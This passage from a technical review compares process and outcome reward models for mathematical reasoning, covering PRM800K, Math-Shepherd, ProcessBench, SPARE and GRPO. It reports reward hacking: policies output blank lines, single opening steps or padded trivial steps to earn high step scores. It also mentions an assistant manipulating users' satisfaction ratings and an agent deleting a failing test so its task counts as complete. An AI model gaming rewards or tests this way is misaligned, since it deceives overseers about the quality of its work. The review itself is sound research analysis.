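Taking the product of the step scores can rank solutions differently from taking the minimum. A solution with four steps at 0.85 has a product of 0.52 and a minimum of 0.85. A solution with three steps at 0.99 and one at 0.60 has a product of 0.58 and a minimum of 0.60, so it ranks higher by product but lower by minimum. The product also penalizes length, since four steps at 0.95 give 0.81 and ten give 0.60.

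Lightman and colleagues also let reviewers label a step neutral, for example if it was valid but unhelpful. They tried both scoring rules with neutral steps counted as correct and then as incorrect. The share of test problems solved varied only from 77.4 to 78.2 percent, a difference of four problems in 500. The product rule with neutral steps counted as correct did best.

### Reviews of grade-school mathematics

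*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision on a task in ordinary language. Reviewers saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. The researchers labeled every later step incorrect too, so their reward model learned to predict whether a solution was correct so far. Its score after the last step therefore covers the whole solution.

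Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the test to become reviewers, and the researchers later dropped the work of four of them. The remaining reviews covered 1,560 solutions to 530 problems and produced 9,856 step labels. The outcome reward model learned from about 680,000 solutions, which a program labeled by checking the final answers. The process reward model started from the outcome model's weights because there were so few human reviews.

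A policy with 70 billion parameters wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and the researchers selected one by majority vote or using a reward model. They measured final-answer error, which is the share of problems answered incorrectly, and reasoning error, which is the share of solutions with a right answer that contain a wrong step. For example, when asked how many face masks a man uses in two days, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct total of 12.

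| How the policy learned | How the researchers selected a solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward for right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Reward for right final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

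The policy trained only on final answers got nearly as many answers right as the one that imitated human solutions, but its reasoning was much worse. The choice of reward model made little difference. Reviewers checked 200 solutions per method, and the reasoning error rate depends heavily on whether a mistake counts when one reviewer reports it or only when both do. The rate for the outcome reward model is 8.3 percent if one report is enough and 0.6 percent if both are required. For the process reward model, the rates are 6.5 and 0.5 percent.

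The outcome reward model learned to approximate the reviewers' judgments without training on them. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer. Training a policy against this reward model instead of final answers reduced reasoning error from 12.4 to 5.5 percent.

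They caution that this may not hold in other fields. In mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer, but elsewhere bad behavior can improve the outcome, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting more satisfaction. The benefit of the human reviews also didn't extend to somewhat harder problems from another dataset, where final-answer error was 67.7 percent when the process reward model selected solutions and 67.6 percent with majority voting.

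### The PRM800K dataset

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used a stronger model, harder problems and far more human review. They used a version of GPT-4 to generate solutions to problems from MATH, a dataset of competition-style questions. The training set, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

In the first phase, which supplied about 5 percent of the labels, reviewers rated several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all of them were bad. This was slow, and many of the alternatives were repetitive. In the second phase reviewers read complete solutions and stopped at the first error. The researchers chose these solutions in ten rounds:

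1. The GPT-4 model writes many solutions to each problem.
2. The latest process reward model scores them.
3. Reviewers receive the highest-scoring solutions among those with a wrong final answer.
4. The researchers retrain the reward model on all the labels so far.

The reward model must have scored at least one step incorrectly in each solution selected this way, so a review is likely to provide useful training data. The share of reviewed solutions that reached the right answer fell from 85 percent in the first phase to 13 percent in the second. Reviewers knew the correct final answer but did not see a worked solution, because seeing one might have biased them toward one method.

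This selection depends on an answer key. A developer overseeing research plans could find the plans the reward model rates highest, but would not know which are bad until an expert reviewed them.

### Selecting from many solutions

Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models by having them pick from as many as 1,860 solutions to each of 500 unseen problems. In the 2024 conference version of their paper, they report that the process reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2 percent of problems, compared with 72.4 percent for an outcome reward model and 69.6 percent for majority voting. They had trained the outcome reward model on about ten times as much data as the process reward model, with labels from checking final answers.

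The process reward model's lead over the outcome reward model grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model got slightly worse with more solutions, because it scored some wrong ones too highly. The process reward model did not show this mild form of over-optimization. But the researchers never trained a policy against either model, which would have put much more optimization pressure on them.

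They also tried questions from exams released after they had compiled GPT-4's training data, with 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics contests) | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |

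The process reward model did best on all four tests, while the outcome reward model did worse than voting on three. Each test is small. In physics, for example, the process reward model beat voting by two questions.

Safer training methods often reduce performance, an effect researchers call an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues describe the tax here as negative, because rewarding reasoning that people endorse also produced more correct answers. They did not know whether this would hold outside mathematics.

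### A large reward model as labeler

The main comparison could not isolate the effect of step labels because the two reward models had trained on different solutions. Final-answer checks also approve solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Testing these two factors separately would have taken many more human reviews. Lightman (2023) explained in a talk, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, that the team could afford to collect its million labels only once.

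The researchers therefore used their large process reward model to label solutions for much smaller reward models, whose base models had used about 200 times less computing in pretraining. The large model was slightly too generous, so they counted a step as incorrect whenever it gave the step more than a 20 percent chance of being wrong. They then trained three kinds of small reward model on identical sets of solutions:

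- One kind learned from the large model's step labels, up to the first error.
- Another learned from a single label per solution, which was "correct" only if the large model approved every step.
- The third learned from a single label based on the final answer.

The small models trained on step labels did best at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Models trained on the large model's single label for each solution did better than models trained on final answers, which shows that approving lucky solutions does harm. The advantage of step labels over single labels is more relevant to distillation. Both used the same solutions and labeler, so the advantage must come from showing the student where the error was.

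These small models learned from a large model that had learned from people, and a developer can measure separately how much accuracy was lost at each stage. For the large model, people can check the solutions it approves. In one published example, it approved a solution that counted five ways to swap balls between two bags when there were ten. Measuring the small model's loss costs less, because the large model can label any number of new solutions, including those the small model rates highest.

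Lightman and colleagues measured only how often the small models picked a right answer, and they didn't include a small model trained directly on the human labels, so their comparison doesn't show how much quality the small models lost by learning from the large one. Even small losses per step could matter. If the large model matches a reviewer on 99 percent of steps, with independent errors, it matches her on every step of a ten-step solution 90 percent of the time. If the small model matches the large one equally well and their errors don't cancel, it matches the reviewer on all ten steps about 82 percent of the time.

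The researchers also used the large model to test the method of choosing solutions for review. Choosing mainly convincing wrong solutions to label was about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random, based on the slopes of two fitted lines. When they retrained the small model that selected the solutions, as they had done with the large one, training became unstable and the results did not improve.

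### What a step review is worth

Marking the first error adds little work to a review, because a reviewer without an answer key has to look for a mistake anyway and can reject the solution once she finds one. The developer gets several labels per solution instead of one. PRM800K has almost 11 labels per solution.

The labels in a PRM800K review, about 11 on average, are not independent. A review of a ten-step solution that stops at the first error has 11 possible results, since the first error can be at any of the ten steps or there can be none. Such a review provides at most 3.5 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a verdict of correct or incorrect. The label ratio should therefore count PRM800K as 75,000 reviews rather than 800,000 labels. In one published record, a reviewer spent 278 seconds on a 16-step solution and stopped at the third step, which factored 200,000 incorrectly.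 If that pace were typical, 75,000 reviews would take about 5,800 hours, or nearly three working years for one person.

Step labels also convey part of the reviewer's reason. A solution's length and overall tone are the same for all its steps, so they can't explain why she accepted the second step and rejected the third. Features of single steps can still mislead the reward model. For example, if wrong steps tend to contain long calculations, it can reduce its loss by scoring steps with long calculations lower. A written explanation would help rule this out, but detailed feedback is harder to collect. Uesato and colleagues at first asked reviewers to correct the mistaken step, and found it difficult to explain precisely what they wanted. Some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution when the model had used a different valid method.

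Step labels should add most when a solution's final answer is right, because checking the answer would miss any flaw in the reasoning. Reviewers also agree least in these cases. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Uesato and colleagues' reviewers scored 0.92 when locating the first error in training solutions, most of which came from problems the policy usually got wrong. They scored only 0.34 when judging whether the reasoning behind a right answer was sound.

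### Human step labels since 2023

*Let's Verify Step by Step* is more than three years old, and the models it used are far behind current ones. *ScalePRM* (2025) still calls PRM800K the most widely used dataset of its kind, but treats the cost of human labels as a bottleneck and generates labels automatically. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a reward model on PRM800K's solutions without using the human labels. It was competitive with several models trained on human step labels when picking the best of eight solutions. This is likely because newer language models can already judge many mathematical steps, so human labels add less.

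A correct step is often harder to define outside mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the correctness of a single action by an AI agent is not clear-cut, so researchers estimate it from the eventual outcome of the task. An agent that searches the wrong folder, for instance, may have made a mistake or sensibly ruled out a possibility. A label based on the outcome doesn't record anyone's judgment of the action itself.

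People also have difficulty agreeing on where errors occur in ordinary prose. In the 2026 *How2Everything* study of everyday instructions, reviewers' agreement fell from 0.59 to 0.31 when they also had to agree on where the first critical failure occurred. A reward model trained on reviewers' locations for these failures would learn from much noisier labels than one trained on grade-school mathematics.

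A task can also be divided into pieces that people judge separately. Uesato and colleagues count OpenAI's book-summary project as process supervision because people judged the summary of each passage instead of reading the whole book. But the reviewer still has to understand each piece. For example, a program can score a chip's layout by its area and power use, but judging the individual design decisions would take detailed expert knowledge. Uesato and colleagues suggest that amplification or debate could help people supply that understanding, though each step review would then cost more.

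## Process reward models trained on automatic labels

Much of the research since PRM800K has replaced the human reviewer with a program or a language model. Whether the result still counts as distilled review depends on what the new labels measure. A human reviewer's label records her judgment of whether a step is valid, even when the final answer is right despite a flawed step. Labels can also be used for credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a solution led to its reward, and they can work well for this without recording anyone's judgment of the step.

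### Finishing a solution many times

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define a good step as one that can lead to the right answer. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it and have a language model, the completer, finish the solution several times. A program then checks each ending against an answer key. This is a Monte Carlo method, meaning that it estimates a probability from repeated random trials. If m of N completions reach the right answer, the step can receive either a soft or a hard label:

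$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{m}{N}, \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } m = 0 \end{cases}$$

The researchers labeled about 440,000 solutions without human review, using eight completions per step. If the solutions averaged six steps, that took about 21 million completions.

The jacket problem from the previous section (80 dollars, less 25 percent, plus 10 percent tax, totaling 66 dollars) shows what such a label can miss. The table gives invented results for one step from each of two solutions.

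| Step | Reviewer's label | Completions that end at 66 dollars | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tax is 10% of 80, or 8 dollars | Incorrect | 5 of 8 | 0.63 | 1 |
| The customer pays 0.75 × 1.10 × 80 dollars | Correct | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The first step is invalid, but in five completions the completer recalculates the tax on the reduced price. The second step is valid, but the completer gets the multiplication wrong every time. Both labels measure the chance of success from that point, so an invalid step that is easy to repair can score higher than a valid step that is hard to continue from.

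Extra completions make the hard label more lenient. If the completer has a chance p of reaching the right answer after an invalid step, the label accepts that step with probability:

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With p at 20 percent, the step passes 59 percent of the time with four completions and 83 percent with eight. The researchers saw this effect when they compared the automatic labels with their own hand labels for 160 steps from grade-school problems. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were 86 percent accurate with four completions but less accurate with more. Soft labels moved closer to the human ones as completions increased, though reward models trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well. The labels were markedly worse when the completer had not been trained on the questions, so the method may be weakest on unfamiliar problems.

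Math-Shepherd also reports that its reward model beat one trained on PRM800K at picking correct solutions to competition problems. The paper suggests two reasons for this. PRM800K's reviewers had read solutions by GPT-4 instead of the models being tested, and the automatic dataset was four times as large. The comparison therefore shows that it helps to have many labels on solutions by the models being tested, but not that the automatic labels were as good as a reviewer's.

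### Locating the first error

Picking a solution with the right answer doesn't require knowing where the wrong ones fail. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, directly tested the ability to locate errors. They collected 3,400 solutions from 12 language models, and people with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first error in each. The researchers required three experts to agree on the result, and discarded about 30 percent of solutions because no three out of five agreed. The experts hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

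A model's score combines a, the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the first error, with b, the share of sound solutions it accepts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A model that accepts everything scores 0.

| Model | Source of step labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion parameters | Monte Carlo | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | People | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to find the error | None | 61.9 |
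| o1-mini, prompted to find the error | None | 87.9 |

On the competition problems, Math-Shepherd accepted 82 percent of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 18 percent of the flawed ones. The model trained on human labels accepted 90 percent of the sound solutions and found the first error in 48 percent of the flawed ones. Part of the gap may come from the base models, since the model trained on human labels started from a newer one specialized in mathematics. Among the prompted models, which date from 2024, o1-mini did far better than any of the specialized reward models in the test.

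Zheng and colleagues give two reasons why Monte Carlo labels fall short. The labels depend on the completer, so they may not suit steps that another model wrote. Solutions can also reach the right answer through wrong steps, and this becomes common as problems get harder. Among solutions with right final answers, the experts found an error in 3.5 percent for grade-school problems, 18.8 percent for the competition problems, and 51.8 percent for the hardest set. Labels based on final answers are therefore least able to replace a reviewer on the hardest problems.

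### Adding a model's judgment

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, combines Monte Carlo estimates with a language model's judgment of each step. *R-PRM* (2025) says this combination reduces noise but still considers the shortage of good step labels unsolved. If Monte Carlo estimates alone accepted 59 percent of invalid steps and the judge alone accepted 20 percent, requiring both to accept a step would let through about 12 percent of invalid steps, assuming their errors were independent.

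The judge makes this method more like review, because it assesses the step itself and not just what follows. But the judge is a model, so a reward model trained on its labels distills an AI reviewer and may miss the same errors. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) lists an average ProcessBench score of 78.3 for the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter reward model and 56.5 for the model trained on human labels. The Qwen model is about ten times as large, so we can't tell from these scores which labels are better.

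### Comparing each step with a reference

In *SPARE*, Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2025) give the labeling model a reference solution. In one pass over a candidate solution, the model matches each step to one or more reference steps, explains whether the step is correct, and then labels it. The researchers compared this method with their own version of the Monte Carlo method, using hand-labeled solutions to 30 grade-school and 56 competition problems.

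| | Monte Carlo | SPARE |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy, grade-school problems | 87.3% | 87.5% |
| Label accuracy, competition problems | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| Average tokens, competition problems | 10,569 | 4,591 |
| Average time, competition problems | 40.5 seconds | 15.5 seconds |

The two methods were about equally accurate. SPARE recognized most valid steps but missed more of the invalid ones, while Monte Carlo labeling identified most invalid steps but rejected more valid ones, like the second step in the jacket table. It likely rejected them because the completer, a model with 8 billion parameters, often failed at competition problems even when it started from correct steps. Monte Carlo labels can therefore be too strict or too lenient, depending on the completer's skill. Rizvi and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

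Reward models trained on SPARE's labels were similarly lenient. On ProcessBench's competition problems, one with 3 billion parameters accepted 89 percent of sound solutions but located the error in only 16 percent of flawed ones. Rizvi and colleagues emphasize that it had about a sixth as much training data as the model trained on human labels. It was also less than half that model's size, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

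SPARE is similar to reviewing with a worked solution in hand, which is how the ProcessBench experts labeled solutions. But it needs a good reference for every problem. An expert judging research plans has no such reference, and writing one for each plan could cost more than reviewing the plan.

### Labels without people or answers

Gadetsky and colleagues train a process reward model without human labels or an answer key. To score a proposed position for the first error, they write a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after the step at that position, then sum the log probabilities that a language model assigns to those signs. This sum is the training objective for human step labels with its sign reversed, but here it measures how plausible the proposed labels are under the language model. They train the process reward model to propose positions that score well.

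They score about 13 solutions together, so that the earlier ones act as examples for the later ones. As a side effect, the language model may assign a high probability to every solution failing at its first step, or to none containing an error, because the pattern repeats. They penalize a batch when more than three-quarters of it follows such a pattern.

The resulting 14-billion-parameter reward model averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 for the same language model judging each solution separately. It still missed the first error in more than half of the flawed solutions. This process distills the language model's existing judgment into a reward model and makes that judgment more consistent. Because it uses no reviewer's standard, any agreement with people comes from what the language model had already learned.

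The earlier finding that this reward model was competitive at picking the best of eight solutions looks less impressive beside its rivals' scores. The table compares ProcessBench averages with the share of problems solved on three mathematics tests when a model picks one of eight solutions. Perfect picks would have solved 69.1 percent.

| Reward model | ProcessBench average | Problems solved by picking from eight |
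|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 31.5 | 60.4% |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 42.1 | 60.8% |
| Unsupervised | 48.4 | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | 56.5 | 60.4% |

A reward model's ability to find errors made almost no difference to how well it picked solutions. A developer who compared label sources only by how well the models picked solutions would conclude that human labels added nothing, even though training on them gave nearly double Math-Shepherd's score at finding errors.

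### Step scores as a reward

Early results from training policies on step scores were encouraging. Math-Shepherd reports that this training raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on grade-school problems from 77.9 to 84.1 percent, compared with 81.8 percent with an outcome reward model. But the reward model soon became less useful for choosing solutions as the policy improved. Before training, using it to choose from 256 solutions to each competition problem gave 37.3 percent accuracy, compared with 35.1 percent for majority voting. After training, it gave 41.1 percent and majority voting gave 42.3 percent.

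Developers have made limited use of learned process reward models in reinforcement learning. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, attribute this to the cost of step labels and to how easily policies exploit the scores. Gadetsky and colleagues also call exploitation a key challenge, citing the 2025 paper on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

A model in training can exploit the way a developer combines step scores. If the reward is their sum, ten trivial steps scored 0.9 each earn 9, while a complete four-step solution scored 0.95 per step earns 3.8. PURE, a method by Cheng and colleagues, uses approximately the lowest step score instead, so adding trivial steps no longer raises the reward. Its developers still consider exploitation inevitable when step scores are the only reward, and recommend also rewarding correct final answers on part of the data.

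Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE to compare two reward models trained on the same PRM800K solutions, one with the human labels and one without. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy trained with the human-labeled model collapsed within 50 updates. Policies trained with that model ended up writing blank lines or a few meaningless words, which earned a score of about 0.65. With the unsupervised reward model, both mathematics policies finished training without visible exploitation. The smaller one averaged 4 points higher on three tests than when it was rewarded only for correct final answers.

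The unsupervised reward model also eventually failed when used to train a general-purpose policy. After about 100 updates, the policy began to write one correct opening step and stop. Asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it only split the equation into two cases, and scored 0.99. PURE lowers a solution's reward for a weak step but does not require an answer, so a single valid step can score highly.

A human reviewer would reject a blank page or an unfinished solution. PRM800K's reviewers read solutions that GPT-4 had written, so they probably had few blank pages to reject, and the reward model learned little about them. This suggests the problem was the coverage of the human labels, not their accuracy. Reviewing the policy's later outputs could fix this problem, as in Ye and Benton's experiments with fresh reviews.

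The researchers also trained a reward model with ordinary supervised learning on the unsupervised model's labels. The policy stopped writing blank answers and put its whole solution into a single step. The kind of exploitation therefore seems to depend mainly on the labels, not the training method. Checking final answers for 10 percent of the data did not reliably delay exploitation, and in one case exploitation came sooner.

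### Credit without step labels

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used training algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, as in the four-rollout example in the first section. It gives every token in an answer the same advantage, based on the reward for the whole answer. Sullivan and Koller prove that when answers begin with the same words, the combined update treats those words as a step whose reward is the average reward of all the answers that share them. The proof assumes one policy update per batch and a common version of the loss that averages over tokens.

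In an example from the paper, six answers receive rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.42. The best answer has the same opening as the two with zero reward. Those three answers average 0.33, so the update makes their opening less likely even though it leads to the best answer. The update also counts this effect three times, once for each answer that shares the opening. Sullivan and Koller propose dividing each token's contribution by the number of answers that share it. In their tests, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 48.4 to 55.8 percent in one setting and from 53.9 to 57.4 percent in another. A 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose 1.6 points in one setting and fell 0.2 in the other.

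Among groups of six answers, 99.8 percent contained a shared opening. Even a few shared words count as an opening, so this figure doesn't measure how much of each answer received its own credit, though the shared portion grew during training.

The implied step reward is a Monte Carlo estimate like Math-Shepherd's, except that it uses the policy's own answers as the completions. It indicates which openings tend to earn a reward, but it can't identify an invalid step in an answer that receives a high final reward, so it does not replace a reviewer. However, it weakens the case for buying step labels only to assign credit.

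Nikulkov reaches a similar result with an ordinary reward model, trained on preferences between whole answers. Such a model normally gives a meaningful score only at the end of an answer. Nikulkov adds two terms to the loss, one that pulls each intermediate score toward the final score and one that pulls it toward the next score. The model then acts as a value function, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. For a model with 32 billion parameters, accuracy at choosing the better of two answers from their first halves rose from 60.1 to 88.9 percent, and accuracy on complete answers did not fall.

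The paper states that these scores measure the expected outcome rather than the quality of the text so far. In one example, the task is to list the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the answer gives 10 instead of 8. The score drops sharply at the error, then partly recovers as later numbers are correct. Those later numbers would not improve a reviewer's label for the wrong one. On ProcessBench, an 8-billion-parameter version trained only on whether final answers were right averaged 44.9, above Math-Shepherd but well below the Qwen team's much larger model.

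Value functions could also help with distillation. A reward model trained on an expert's verdicts on complete research plans can score a plan after each step without further reviews. These scores would show where a plan starts to look likely to fail, which may not be where the expert would locate the fault.

### Current results and agents

The reward models that locate errors best in these comparisons were trained on large sets of step labels. But the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, below the 87.9 of o1-mini, a general model that was only prompted for the task. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) introduces a training method that beat a supervised process reward model by 9.2 percent in the same experimental setup. Still, a Qwen model trained on large-scale step labels had the best overall ProcessBench score among the reward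 models the paper compared, while one trained on pseudo-labels scored very low. The Qwen team's labels came partly from Monte Carlo estimates and a model judge, so this result supports careful step labels in general, not human labels in particular.

For AI agents, which act over many steps, recent methods mostly use step rewards to assign credit. Sullivan and Koller describe a version of GRPO by Feng and colleagues that adds a step-level advantage to the usual advantage for the whole task. Ji and colleagues branch an agent's attempts into a tree and derive step rewards from the final outcomes. Neither method requires anyone to define a correct action, which helps where even experts would disagree. But if an agent deletes a failing test and the task then counts as complete, an outcome-based method would credit the deletion, whereas a reviewer who read the record could mark it as wrong.
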